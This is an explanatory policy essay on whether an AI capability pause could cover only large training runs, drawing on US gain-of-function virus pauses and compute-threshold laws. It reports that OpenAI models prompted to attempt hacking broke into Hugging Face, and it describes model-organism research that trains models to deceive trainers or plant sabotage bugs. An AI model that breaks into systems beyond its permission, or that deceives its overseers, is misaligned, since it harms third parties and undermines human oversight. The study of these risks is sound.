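# Can a pause on dangerous AI capability research be limited to large-scale training?

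## What a pause on dangerous AI capability research would cover

A pause on dangerous AI capability research is a proposed legal ban, lasting for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met, on work that makes AI systems more dangerous. Capability research is work intended to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. People who favour a pause fear that developers will build systems nobody can control, or systems that help terrorists make weapons. Some proposals would stop only the largest training runs, which need buildings full of specialised chips. Others would also stop research into better methods, much of which can be done without such visible facilities. Whether the narrower ban would be enough depends on how much AI improves through larger training runs and how much through better methods.

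### How a model is made, and how it gets better

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, split into small pieces called tokens, and predicts the next token. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In a long first stage called pre-training, developers run the model on an enormous body of text, measure how wrong each prediction was, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the model can write, translate and program.

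All of it is arithmetic, and engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, each token costs about six FLOP per parameter: two to produce the guess and four to work out the corrections. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is therefore roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The H100, an Nvidia chip designed for this work, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, the training would take about 17 days on ten thousand H100s and about 59 years on eight.

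The most obvious way to get a better model is to use more training compute, with more parameters, more text or both. This is scale-based work. Another way is to improve the method so that the same compute produces a better model, through changes such as a different model design, cleaner data or a better rule for adjusting the parameters. This is called algorithmic progress. Most of it comes in small steps, but some steps are large. *Why a research ban?* from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites a single 2017 paper whose algorithm made it practical to train useful language models on commercial chips.

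Developers can also use computing power to improve a model's performance after pre-training. In post-training they train the model further, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that turn out well. And they can let it run for longer on each question, which uses more inference compute, the computing needed to run a trained model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explained in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a recorded debate from late 2025, how this changed his view. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI, partly because he doubted that another tenfold increase in pre-training compute would yield a model that could help someone make a bioweapon. Then OpenAI released o1, which reasoned at length before it answered, and performance in hacking, mathematics and biology rose sharply. Ball decided that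 the risk was now real enough for a targeted law, and he supported a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. A rule that counted only pre-training compute could have missed the change that persuaded him.

### "Gain-of-function" research in AI

The phrase "gain-of-function research" comes from biology, where it means research that gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The disputed work makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) records that the US government prohibited federal support for a defined class of dangerous gain-of-function research in July 2026. People who worry about AI had borrowed the phrase well before then.

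Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who debated Ball and heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, based the comparison on liability. If an experiment on a virus started a pandemic, neither the researcher nor the university could pay for millions of deaths, so the threat of a lawsuit restrains them too little. Governments therefore require approval in advance and grade laboratories by how dangerous their work is. Tegmark thinks the same reasoning applies to AI companies' plans to build automated AI researchers, which might design their own successors. He asked why the law should restrict the biological work but not "digital gain of function research".

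Ball accepted the point about liability but objected on practical grounds that models are information, and information is very hard to regulate. He argued that biosecurity policy works because it acts at physical choke points, such as high-containment laboratories and the firms that synthesise DNA to order. He meant this as a reason to leave models alone and guard the places where they could do harm. His argument is just as relevant to how a pause should be written, because the chips used for large-scale training are also a physical choke point, whereas there is none for new ideas about training.

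Others have drawn different lessons from the analogy with gain-of-function research. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a forum post, considers whether campaigners should first win a ban on the biological research as practice for winning one on AI, though its author recalls that leading biosecurity people saw easier ways to make progress in their own field. Joe Borelli, a Republican former minority leader of the New York City Council, used the comparison in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) but called prohibition too extreme for AI. He asked instead for compulsory reporting of incidents, "speed limits" on development and a deal with China. People can therefore accept the analogy in full and still disagree about whether to stop the research.

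In online discussion of such a ban, some people proposed early on to limit it to new large models. They argued that this would be easier to enforce because training a large model takes so much compute, whereas nobody knows how to stop an academic from thinking of a better way to structure one. Even if someone did, they added, it would be hard to separate that thinking from alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. One reply accepted the narrower ban as useful but held that the research itself also had to become morally unacceptable. Neither side claimed that limiting large models would stop people from developing better methods, but they disagreed about whether a pause needed to stop them.

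"Dangerous AI capability research" can also mean safety research that deliberately gives a model a dangerous trait in order to study it, and a drafter has to distinguish the two uses. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research agenda from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposes producing small examples of the most worrying failures in the laboratory, such as a system that deceives the people training it, because researchers had almost no strong evidence about them. Critics compare this with making a new pathogen to see what it does, and they worry about a leak. Defenders answer that a virologist's new pathogen would probably never have existed otherwise, while companies are on course to build misaligned systems anyway, so it is better to encounter the problem first in a small model. They add that the trait can often be a harmless stand-in. For example, researchers can test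 whether reviewers catch sabotage by training a model to insert a bug that deletes one particular file.

(A third use has nothing to do with AI as the thing enhanced. When Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September 2026 of "gain-of-function work" done with Claude, he meant experiments on the chikungunya virus, as Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, explains.)

The pause discussed here would cover research that raises general capability. A poorly worded ban could miss that research and restrict safety work instead. For example, a ban on "research that gives an AI system dangerous abilities", which is roughly how one would describe the biological case, would cover a small experiment in which researchers train a model to deceive, even though the experiment uses little compute and does nothing to advance the most powerful systems. It would not cover a method that makes all training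 30% cheaper, because the method does not itself give a system a dangerous ability. *What's in a Pause?*, an essay that favours a multilateral moratorium, says that no ban would stop research to make future systems safer, provided the research does not itself involve building dangerous systems. But the model-organisms programme works by building systems with dangerous traits, so an exemption for it would have to specify how large or how capable those models may be.

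The border between the two kinds of work is also not always clear. Borelli's example of an AI "lab leak" is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By his account, OpenAI had prompted unreleased models to attempt advanced hacking. This attempt to elicit a dangerous ability triggered the break-in, which the models' general capability made possible.

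### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone drafting a pause must first decide what it would stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Brookings published *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* in response. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. According to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), there were bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain by September 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial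 Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting research as well as training.

Ball thinks a ban on superintelligence fails because the law would have to define superintelligence. He imagines a model that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and outperforms every human lawyer and programmer. It would meet most legal definitions, but he sees nothing inherently dangerous in it. He expects that legislators would in practice ban whatever model was two generations ahead. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society will not accept and require each company to show independent experts that its system will not cause them. As Ball pointed out, that is a licensing system rather than a pause. Most of Tegmark's examples, such as the rules for drugs and restaurants, regulate what a firm may sell, whereas a research pause has to apply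 earlier. His example of nuclear reactors is closer, because a builder must demonstrate a low risk of meltdown before construction starts.

The drafter then needs a measurable trigger for the rule. "More powerful than GPT-4" is a poor one, because nobody can measure a model's power before training it. A compute threshold, meaning an amount of training compute above which a duty or ban applies, avoids this problem, and some laws already use one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) builds a draft treaty around such a threshold. Another possible trigger is the number of chips somebody owns. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, also from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that nobody should own more than about eight H100s without monitoring. The limit is deliberately low, though the article does not claim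 that nine would be dangerous. It argues that a limit set too low hampers a few hobbyists, while one set too high kills everyone. The figure therefore depends on a judgement about danger as well as on engineering, and a reader who thinks extinction much less likely will want a different number.

Someone would also have to verify compliance with a pause. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes restrictions on research and an international body to monitor development and enforce a ban on large-scale training. He admits that inspectors would find it hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Ball argues that if a regulator can block general-purpose models, industries that stand to lose from AI will use that power to protect themselves, and that if only a few approved groups may do the forbidden research, they will become a monopoly.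 These objections apply more to vague powers than to a pause as such, because an inspector who may check only whether a training run exceeded a stated number of operations has little room to protect any industry.

Where a pause must apply depends on how long it is meant to last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a short pause could be domestic, since most of the leading development happens in the United States, but that a long one needs global enforcement. The halt it favors might last years, decades or centuries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to such a halt.

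### The case for and against limiting the pause to scale

The main argument for stopping only large-scale work is that this would be easier to enforce. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 or more, so the ten thousand chips in the example above would cost at least $300 million, not counting buildings and electricity. Few organisations can spend that much, and those that do must buy from what *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls "a very specific supply chain", so a government can track the chips from the factory onwards. University groups with a handful of chips could continue their work, as could most safety researchers, and officials would not have to read papers to decide which ideas are too dangerous to publish. A limit on scale would also slow some work on methods, because researchers at the leading companies use a lot of compute to test their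 ideas.

However, training methods keep improving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability have historically fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a six-month pause would see the requirement fall by about two-fifths, which a drafter could probably accept. Over five years it would fall 243-fold, and the training run that would take eight H100s 59 years would take them about three months, if the model fit in their memory. The past rate may not continue, especially under a limit that makes experiments harder, but even if efficiency only doubled each year, the same point would arrive in about eight years. A fixed threshold would by then permit the training it was written to prevent, while a threshold lowered to keep pace would cover more and smaller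 owners of chips. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that if powerful AI ever became trainable on consumer hardware, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would become onerous and would fail sooner. For that reason, the book reluctantly supports restricting the research too. Anyone who wants a pause to last for decades has to explain what will happen to methods in the meantime.

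## What the pauses on virus research covered and how they worked

Since 2012, virologists and the US government have tried several times to stop one kind of research without stopping the rest of virology. Anyone drafting a pause on AI capability research faces the same task, and can check how each attempt defined the forbidden work and roughly how much it stopped.

### The ferret experiments and the moratorium of 2012

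The dispute began with H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between humans. By 2011, two teams with US government funding had altered the virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. The teams wanted to know which mutations might let the virus spread among humans, so that health officials could prepare.

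Officials first tried to control the information. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out details that would help someone misuse the work. The board had no legal power to insist, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). In March 2012 the board changed its mind and supported full publication of revised versions of both papers, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

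In January 2012, the papers' main authors and 37 colleagues agreed to pause for 60 days any work on highly pathogenic H5N1 "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals". They also promised not to experiment with live viruses that had already passed between ferrets. The signatories decided for themselves which of their work the pause covered, so no official kept a list of what they stopped. The promise applied regardless of who funded the research or where it took place, but it bound only those who signed. The pause lasted a year instead of 60 days, and the signatories ended it in January 2013.

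This definition covered only one virus and one property. The pause also depended on the field being so small that 39 people could represent most of it.

### The funding pause of 2014

The next pause followed several accidents at American government laboratories in 2014. Staff shipped live anthrax they believed was inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. None of the accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they weakened the assumption that the best laboratories could contain one.

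On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for certain research on influenza and on SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that cause severe respiratory disease (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause applied to projects that "may be reasonably anticipated to confer attributes" making one of these viruses more harmful or more transmissible "in mammals via the respiratory route". The agency funding a project decided whether it met this definition, and the head of the agency could grant an exception if the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

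The pause was weaker for work already under way. According to a U.S. Government Q&A (2014), officials stopped covered work under contract, while scientists with existing grants only had to consider pausing voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, initially wrote to the leaders of 18 projects. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that NIH director Francis Collins later put the number paused at 21 and said 10 eventually received exemptions. Seven of the exemptions came within about two months. By 2017, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, Collins thought the other 11 studies were "probably obsolete".

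Officials could only ask privately funded scientists to pause their work. Abroad, the pause applied only to research funded by the US government, so laboratories with other funding could continue. KRCU Public Radio's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) describes how Fouchier, in the Netherlands, received stop-work orders because NIH funded his research.

The government expected to finish in less than a year, with six months for deliberation and three for writing a new policy. But the pause had no end date and would last until the new policy existed, which took three years and two months. A similar delay would matter a great deal for AI. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, as the historical estimate cited earlier suggests, it would fall about 32-fold over the time the pause lasted.

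### What "reasonably anticipated" caught and missed

Whether the 2014 text covered a project depended on what the research was expected to produce. This caused problems almost immediately for scientists who were adapting MERS to mice. The virus did not make ordinary laboratory mice ill enough for testing drugs and vaccines, so researchers were changing it to sicken them. The text covered this work because it applied to viruses expected to become more harmful to mammals, and the researchers fully expected the new virus to harm mice more. Yet they had little reason to think it would become worse for people. Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert who had criticised the ferret experiments, agreed that this research should resume, and NIH exempted all five MERS mouse projects. A definition that said "humans" instead of "mammals" would have avoided the problem, but it would also have let the ferret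 teams argue that their viruses were only known to spread among ferrets.

The U.S. funding pause was meant to spare surveillance. It excluded the testing of naturally occurring viruses unless scientists could expect the tests to make a virus more dangerous. But Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital received an order that also stopped her monitoring of circulating flu, as KBIA's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports. One likely reason is that the definition applied to individual experiments, while NIH sent letters covering whole projects that might contain such experiments and asked the scientists to identify which ones counted.

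Researchers also complained that the pause could hamper work on seasonal flu vaccines and antiviral drugs, according to UW–Madison's *Viral-research moratorium called too broad*. The pause applied to every influenza virus, including mild ones. Vaccine developers alter flu viruses to make them grow faster, so they might have had to show that a faster-growing strain would not also be more harmful.

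In a December 2014 editorial, *Vagueness and Costs of the Pause on Gain-of-Function (GOF) Experiments*, Imperiale and Casadevall argued that the pause's wording, read literally, could cover simply growing influenza viruses or coronaviruses. These viruses carry their genes as RNA, and the enzyme that copies RNA makes about one mistake per copy. Growing them therefore produces mutants, and any expert could "reasonably anticipate" that some would be more dangerous. In practice, a dangerous mutant is very unlikely to take over unless the experimenter selects for it. The two microbiologists proposed that officials consider an experiment's intent before stopping it. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs American legislators, described the moratorium as depending on intent, although the official definition never used the word.

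Epstein defends relying on a forecast of an experiment's results because a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to apply before anyone knows those results. A rule based on intent alone would also miss a scientist who enhances a virus while trying to learn something else.

The best-known project outside the pause was NIH-funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, and it shows how much depended on who made the prediction. Scientists there took one virus and gave it spike proteins, the parts that attach to cells, from other bat viruses. They then tested the combined viruses in mice that carried the human version of the protein the spike attaches to. NIH decided that the pause did not apply, but it required the scientists to stop and report back if any combined virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. This condition relied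 partly on measurement instead of prediction, although the measurement could be made only after the virus had been created.

NIH says this project could not have produced the virus that caused COVID-19, because the viruses involved were too different genetically. That virus's origin remains unsettled. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul accused NIH of having funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious-disease institute, denied it. Epstein says this part of their dispute arose because they defined the term differently. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, which the Wuhan research did, while Fauci meant work covered by the government's review policy.

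### From a pause to case-by-case review

In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted a review framework and ended the pause for its own funding. Other departments were to remain under the pause until they wrote their own frameworks, but none did.

The new definition covered any experiment that would enhance a pathogen into one that was "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in humans, whatever organism the scientists had started from, instead of listing specific viruses. A department-level panel reviewed such proposals, so the agency that wanted to fund the work did not make the final decision. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt. The framework covered federally funded work at home and abroad, but not private research.

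The panel reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, the department funded only the less dangerous parts of another, and the last was rejected. Yet in a survey of 361 biosafety professionals, 63 said that their institution did work that might create such pathogens. Several of them may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. If not, as Epstein points out, most of the relevant research went unreviewed.

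The framework also required that any new pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never arise outside the laboratory, studying it protects nobody and the laboratory is the only likely source of an outbreak. Defenders of model-organism research in AI argue similarly that companies are on course to build misaligned systems anyway. On the same grounds, the drafter of a pause could exempt only experiments on dangerous traits that might credibly appear in ordinary AI development.

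The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It lowered the threshold from "highly virulent" to causing moderate or severe disease, and it removed the automatic exemptions for surveillance and vaccines. It kept federal funding agencies and a department-level panel in charge. It also finally defined "reasonably anticipated" to mean that relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excluded results that were technically possible but highly unlikely. This definition largely answers the objection about RNA mutations that the editorial had raised ten years earlier.

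Epstein nevertheless found two gaps. The policy referred to modifying a pathogen, so it did not cover making a harmless microbe dangerous or designing a new pathogen from scratch. It also dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. Private research remained outside the policy because a 2022 law gave the White House authority only over federally funded research.

### The executive order of May 2025

President Trump issued an order on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy. In the meantime, it ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries and required agencies to suspend it in the United States.

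CITI Program (2025), which trains research staff, says NIH told the institutions it funds to search their own portfolios by 30 June. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so they were very different from the experiments that started the debate.

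The replacement policy came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and reviving an extinct one. The prohibition covers intended, actual and likely outcomes, and it applies to any biological agent. Research that "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes goes to a single independent review body, which is supposed to make a recommendation to the funding agency within 90 days.

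Another of the seven outcomes is "altering the host range" of an agent, which means changing the species it can infect. Scientists who adapt a human virus to mice may be doing that. The list could therefore again cover work like the MERS projects, which officials had to rescue twelve years earlier. Funding for such work would then depend on what somebody considers a significant consequence for society.

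Under the policy, an institution that receives federal money must also report its privately funded work of this kind each year. Institutions with no federal money are only strongly encouraged to follow it, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. Research done purely on computers remains permitted unless it involves foreign countries, institutions or individuals that the government has listed as a concern. A government group will instead monitor the use of AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

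Supporters of stricter rules disagree about the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for such rules, thinks it could prove too permissive or too strict in practice. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the separate review of doubtful cases because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. The policy takes effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Suspensions under the order continue until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists.

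### How far the comparison with AI holds

This history gives some support to Tegmark, who wants AI companies to get approval before doing dangerous research. The government stopped experiments before any had caused an outbreak, and most virologists could continue their other work. But the 2014 pause had three advantages that a pause on AI would mostly lack.

The funding pause named three viruses, so officials could begin by searching their grants for those names. AI research has no equivalent list, because the same methods are used to build both harmless and dangerous systems. Virus research also took place in identifiable laboratories, and American law requires registration to hold certain pathogens. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, though a data centre with ten thousand specialised chips is at least as easy to find as a virology laboratory.

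The biggest difference between virus research and AI research is who funds it. The Department of Health and Human Services had paid for the ferret experiments, so its agencies could later halt such work by letter, without new legislation. The leading AI companies rely on investors and customers, so withdrawing government grants for AI research would mainly hurt universities. A pause that covered the companies would require legal power over private research, which none of the American virus policies had. Supporters of a limit on scale can answer that control over chips might replace control over grants.

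Ball's account of how biosecurity works leaves out the pauses, which operated mainly through funding. But the ferret papers support his objection that information is hard to regulate. Once the experiments were finished, the advisory board could not keep the details out of print, and it eventually recommended publication. A better training method is more like those details than like the virus, because other people can use it as soon as they read about it.

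The 2014 definition would also work badly if rewritten for AI. A law banning research "reasonably anticipated" to make a model better at hacking would cover almost every large training run, because general training tends to improve programming and hacking together, much as growing an RNA virus always produces mutants. A law based on intent would exempt those runs, since their developers want a generally capable model, but it would still cover the small safety experiments described earlier. Neither law would clearly cover a cheaper training method.

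A compute threshold does not depend on a forecast, but a pause also changes what researchers choose to work on. Imperiale and Casadevall warned in 2014 that students and young scientists who lose a project move to another and may not come back, which they considered a loss for virology. If a limit on scale displaced AI researchers in the same way, some would probably turn to methods that need less compute.

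## Setting a limit by parameters, chips or training compute

To limit a pause to large-scale work, a drafter has to define "large" by something a developer can calculate before training starts. The usual measures are the number of parameters in the model, the number of chips someone owns, and the total number of operations in the training run. A developer can often keep one of these low while another grows, so which projects the pause would stop depends on the measure chosen.

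### Parameters

Parameters are easy to check, because anyone who has the model can count them. But the count doesn't show how much text the model was trained on. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, estimates that training Qwen3-1.7B on 36 trillion tokens took about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, while training Tri-7B on 2 trillion tokens took about 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. Qwen3-1.7B used about four times as much compute, even though it has only 1.7 billion parameters and Tri-7B has 7 billion.

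Some models also use only part of themselves at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer divides much of the model into sections called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters that a token passes through are the active parameters. Only these do any arithmetic for that token, so the rule of thumb for training compute becomes

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

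In an ordinary model, every parameter is active. Two models from 2024 show how much difference this makes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an ordinary model, and *LLMs4All* (2025) gives those for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
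| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × active parameters × tokens) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama, yet its training used less than a tenth of the compute. A ban on models with more than 500 billion parameters would have stopped DeepSeek-V3 and allowed Llama. A ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would have done the reverse. Neither ban would have reliably picked out the more capable model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the developer's own tests, in which DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama on most benchmarks before post-training, especially in mathematics and programming.

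A compute limit also needs a rule for counting the training compute of a mixture of experts. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complains that existing rules lack one. If an official applied the formula to all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, the result would be 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than Llama's total and 18 times the operations the training needed. Hooker recommends counting the compute of every expert, since they all contribute to the model's performance. The formula with active parameters already does this, because it counts the operations each expert performs on the tokens sent to it.

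Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give another reason not to rely on parameters. A developer can remove many of them after training (pruning) without necessarily making the model less capable. A model that exceeded a parameter limit during training could therefore be under it by the time an inspector arrived.

### Chips

A chip is a physical object, so an official can count chips before anyone trains anything. But a chip count fixes how fast a developer can work and leaves the total open:

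training compute = chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds

At an H100's practical speed of about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 29 days on 10,000 chips and 289 days on 1,000. A six-month pause that let everyone keep 1,000 chips would prevent such a run, but a two-year pause with the same limit would leave time for two. A company would not normally choose to train for 289 days, because competitors with more chips would overtake it, but it would have less reason to worry about that if the pause kept everyone to 1,000 chips.

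The limit on chips therefore has to fall as the pause gets longer. To make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP impossible for five years, a pause would have to limit each owner to about 160 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one draft treaty that regulates anyone with more than 16 H100s and bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take almost exactly five years to reach that training limit.

Chips also get faster. According to Heim and Koessler, the A100, which Nvidia sold before the H100, has a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, less than a third of the H100's. A rule that counted devices would therefore allow more computing with every new generation, as Hooker points out. A drafter can avoid this by using operations per second instead. The 2023 US executive order on AI required companies to report computing clusters above a certain speed, and two of the proposals in *How to Catch a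 GPU* would prohibit speeds above 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The higher figure is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

Chip records can still help a regulator estimate total training compute. DeepSeek reported that training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens would therefore take about 2.7 million chip-hours, or 54 days on the 2,048 chips the company used. Dividing the training run's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by those hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, which is a plausible speed. If a company declared far less compute than its chips could have done in the time, an inspector would have a reason to ask what else the chips were doing.

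### Training compute in law

Several laws already use total training compute as a trigger.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Notify the government; report security measures and test results |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notify the European Commission; test the model; reduce serious risks; report incidents |
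| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks and transparency reports; report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits |

None of these laws bans a training run. They require developers to disclose, test or protect a model, and most of the requirements apply to large companies. In California, for example, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The penalties are also suited to enforcing such requirements. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million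 per violation, and Illinois up to $3 million for repeat violations, as National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, at a price they call optimistic. A $1 million fine would not deter a company prepared to spend that much on a forbidden run.

The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* calls them a de facto national framework. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms that there is no comprehensive federal law on AI. Congress is considering several bills, some of which would let officials suspend dangerous systems, but Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*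 that none has become law. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The order leaves the director of the National Security Agency to set the training-compute threshold for inclusion.

Nobody derived the figures of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ from a measurement of danger. Hooker found no justification for either number in the policies that use them. Heim and Koessler explain them by the training compute of the leading models in 2024, when 10²⁵ covered a few existing models and 10²⁶ was above every officially reported one. Leading developers have since passed the higher figure. Mondaq counted a handful of models above 10²⁶ by July 2026, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 81 of them by the end of 2028, along with 165 above 10²⁵. Under a reporting law, that growth would mean more paperwork, but a ban at either threshold would stop developers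 from training roughly that many models.

Proposals for a ban vary much more than the laws do. *How to Catch a GPU* lists limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range.

### Whether a filter can serve as a ban

The argument for setting a limit by compute is that compute is easy to measure. Heim and Koessler argue that developers already estimate the compute for a large run, because they have to plan and pay for it, so a regulator can learn the figure before training begins. A company that rents out chips can confirm the figure without seeing the customer's data or methods. A developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold will, with the same methods, get a weaker model, so the obvious way to evade the rule also reduces the risk. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that officials can detect large collections of chips and that suppliers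 can refuse to sell chips.

According to Heim and Koessler, more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean more risk. Each of these relationships is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Hooker thinks the proxy is too crude even for existing laws. Her main evidence is that small models have improved quickly. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters, the best scores on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B also outperformed Falcon 180B, an earlier model with more than 20 times as many parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than against a parameter limit, since developers now train small models on far more text. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *UberWeb*'s list used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a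 model with 180 billion parameters would take that much compute with only about 670 billion tokens. But Hooker also points to better data, better model designs and techniques applied after training, which can all raise ability with little or no added training compute.

She also found loopholes in the wording. The 2023 order's lower threshold for biology applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could keep such data just under half of the total and use the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. The rules also didn't explain how to treat several models that work together, so it is unclear whether anyone has to add up their compute if each stays below the threshold.

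Defenders reply that thresholds are meant to select models for testing, and that Hooker criticises them for failing at a different job. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a regulator that uses compute to decide which models to test and imposes restrictions only if the tests find something dangerous. Testing every model would cost small companies a great deal, and most of the models tested would be harmless. The article accepts that some small models beat larger ones but says that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. DeepSeek-V3, released after the article, fits this claim poorly, although one model does not overturn the general pattern. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly defends registration duties, arguing that registering a harmless model does almost no damage.

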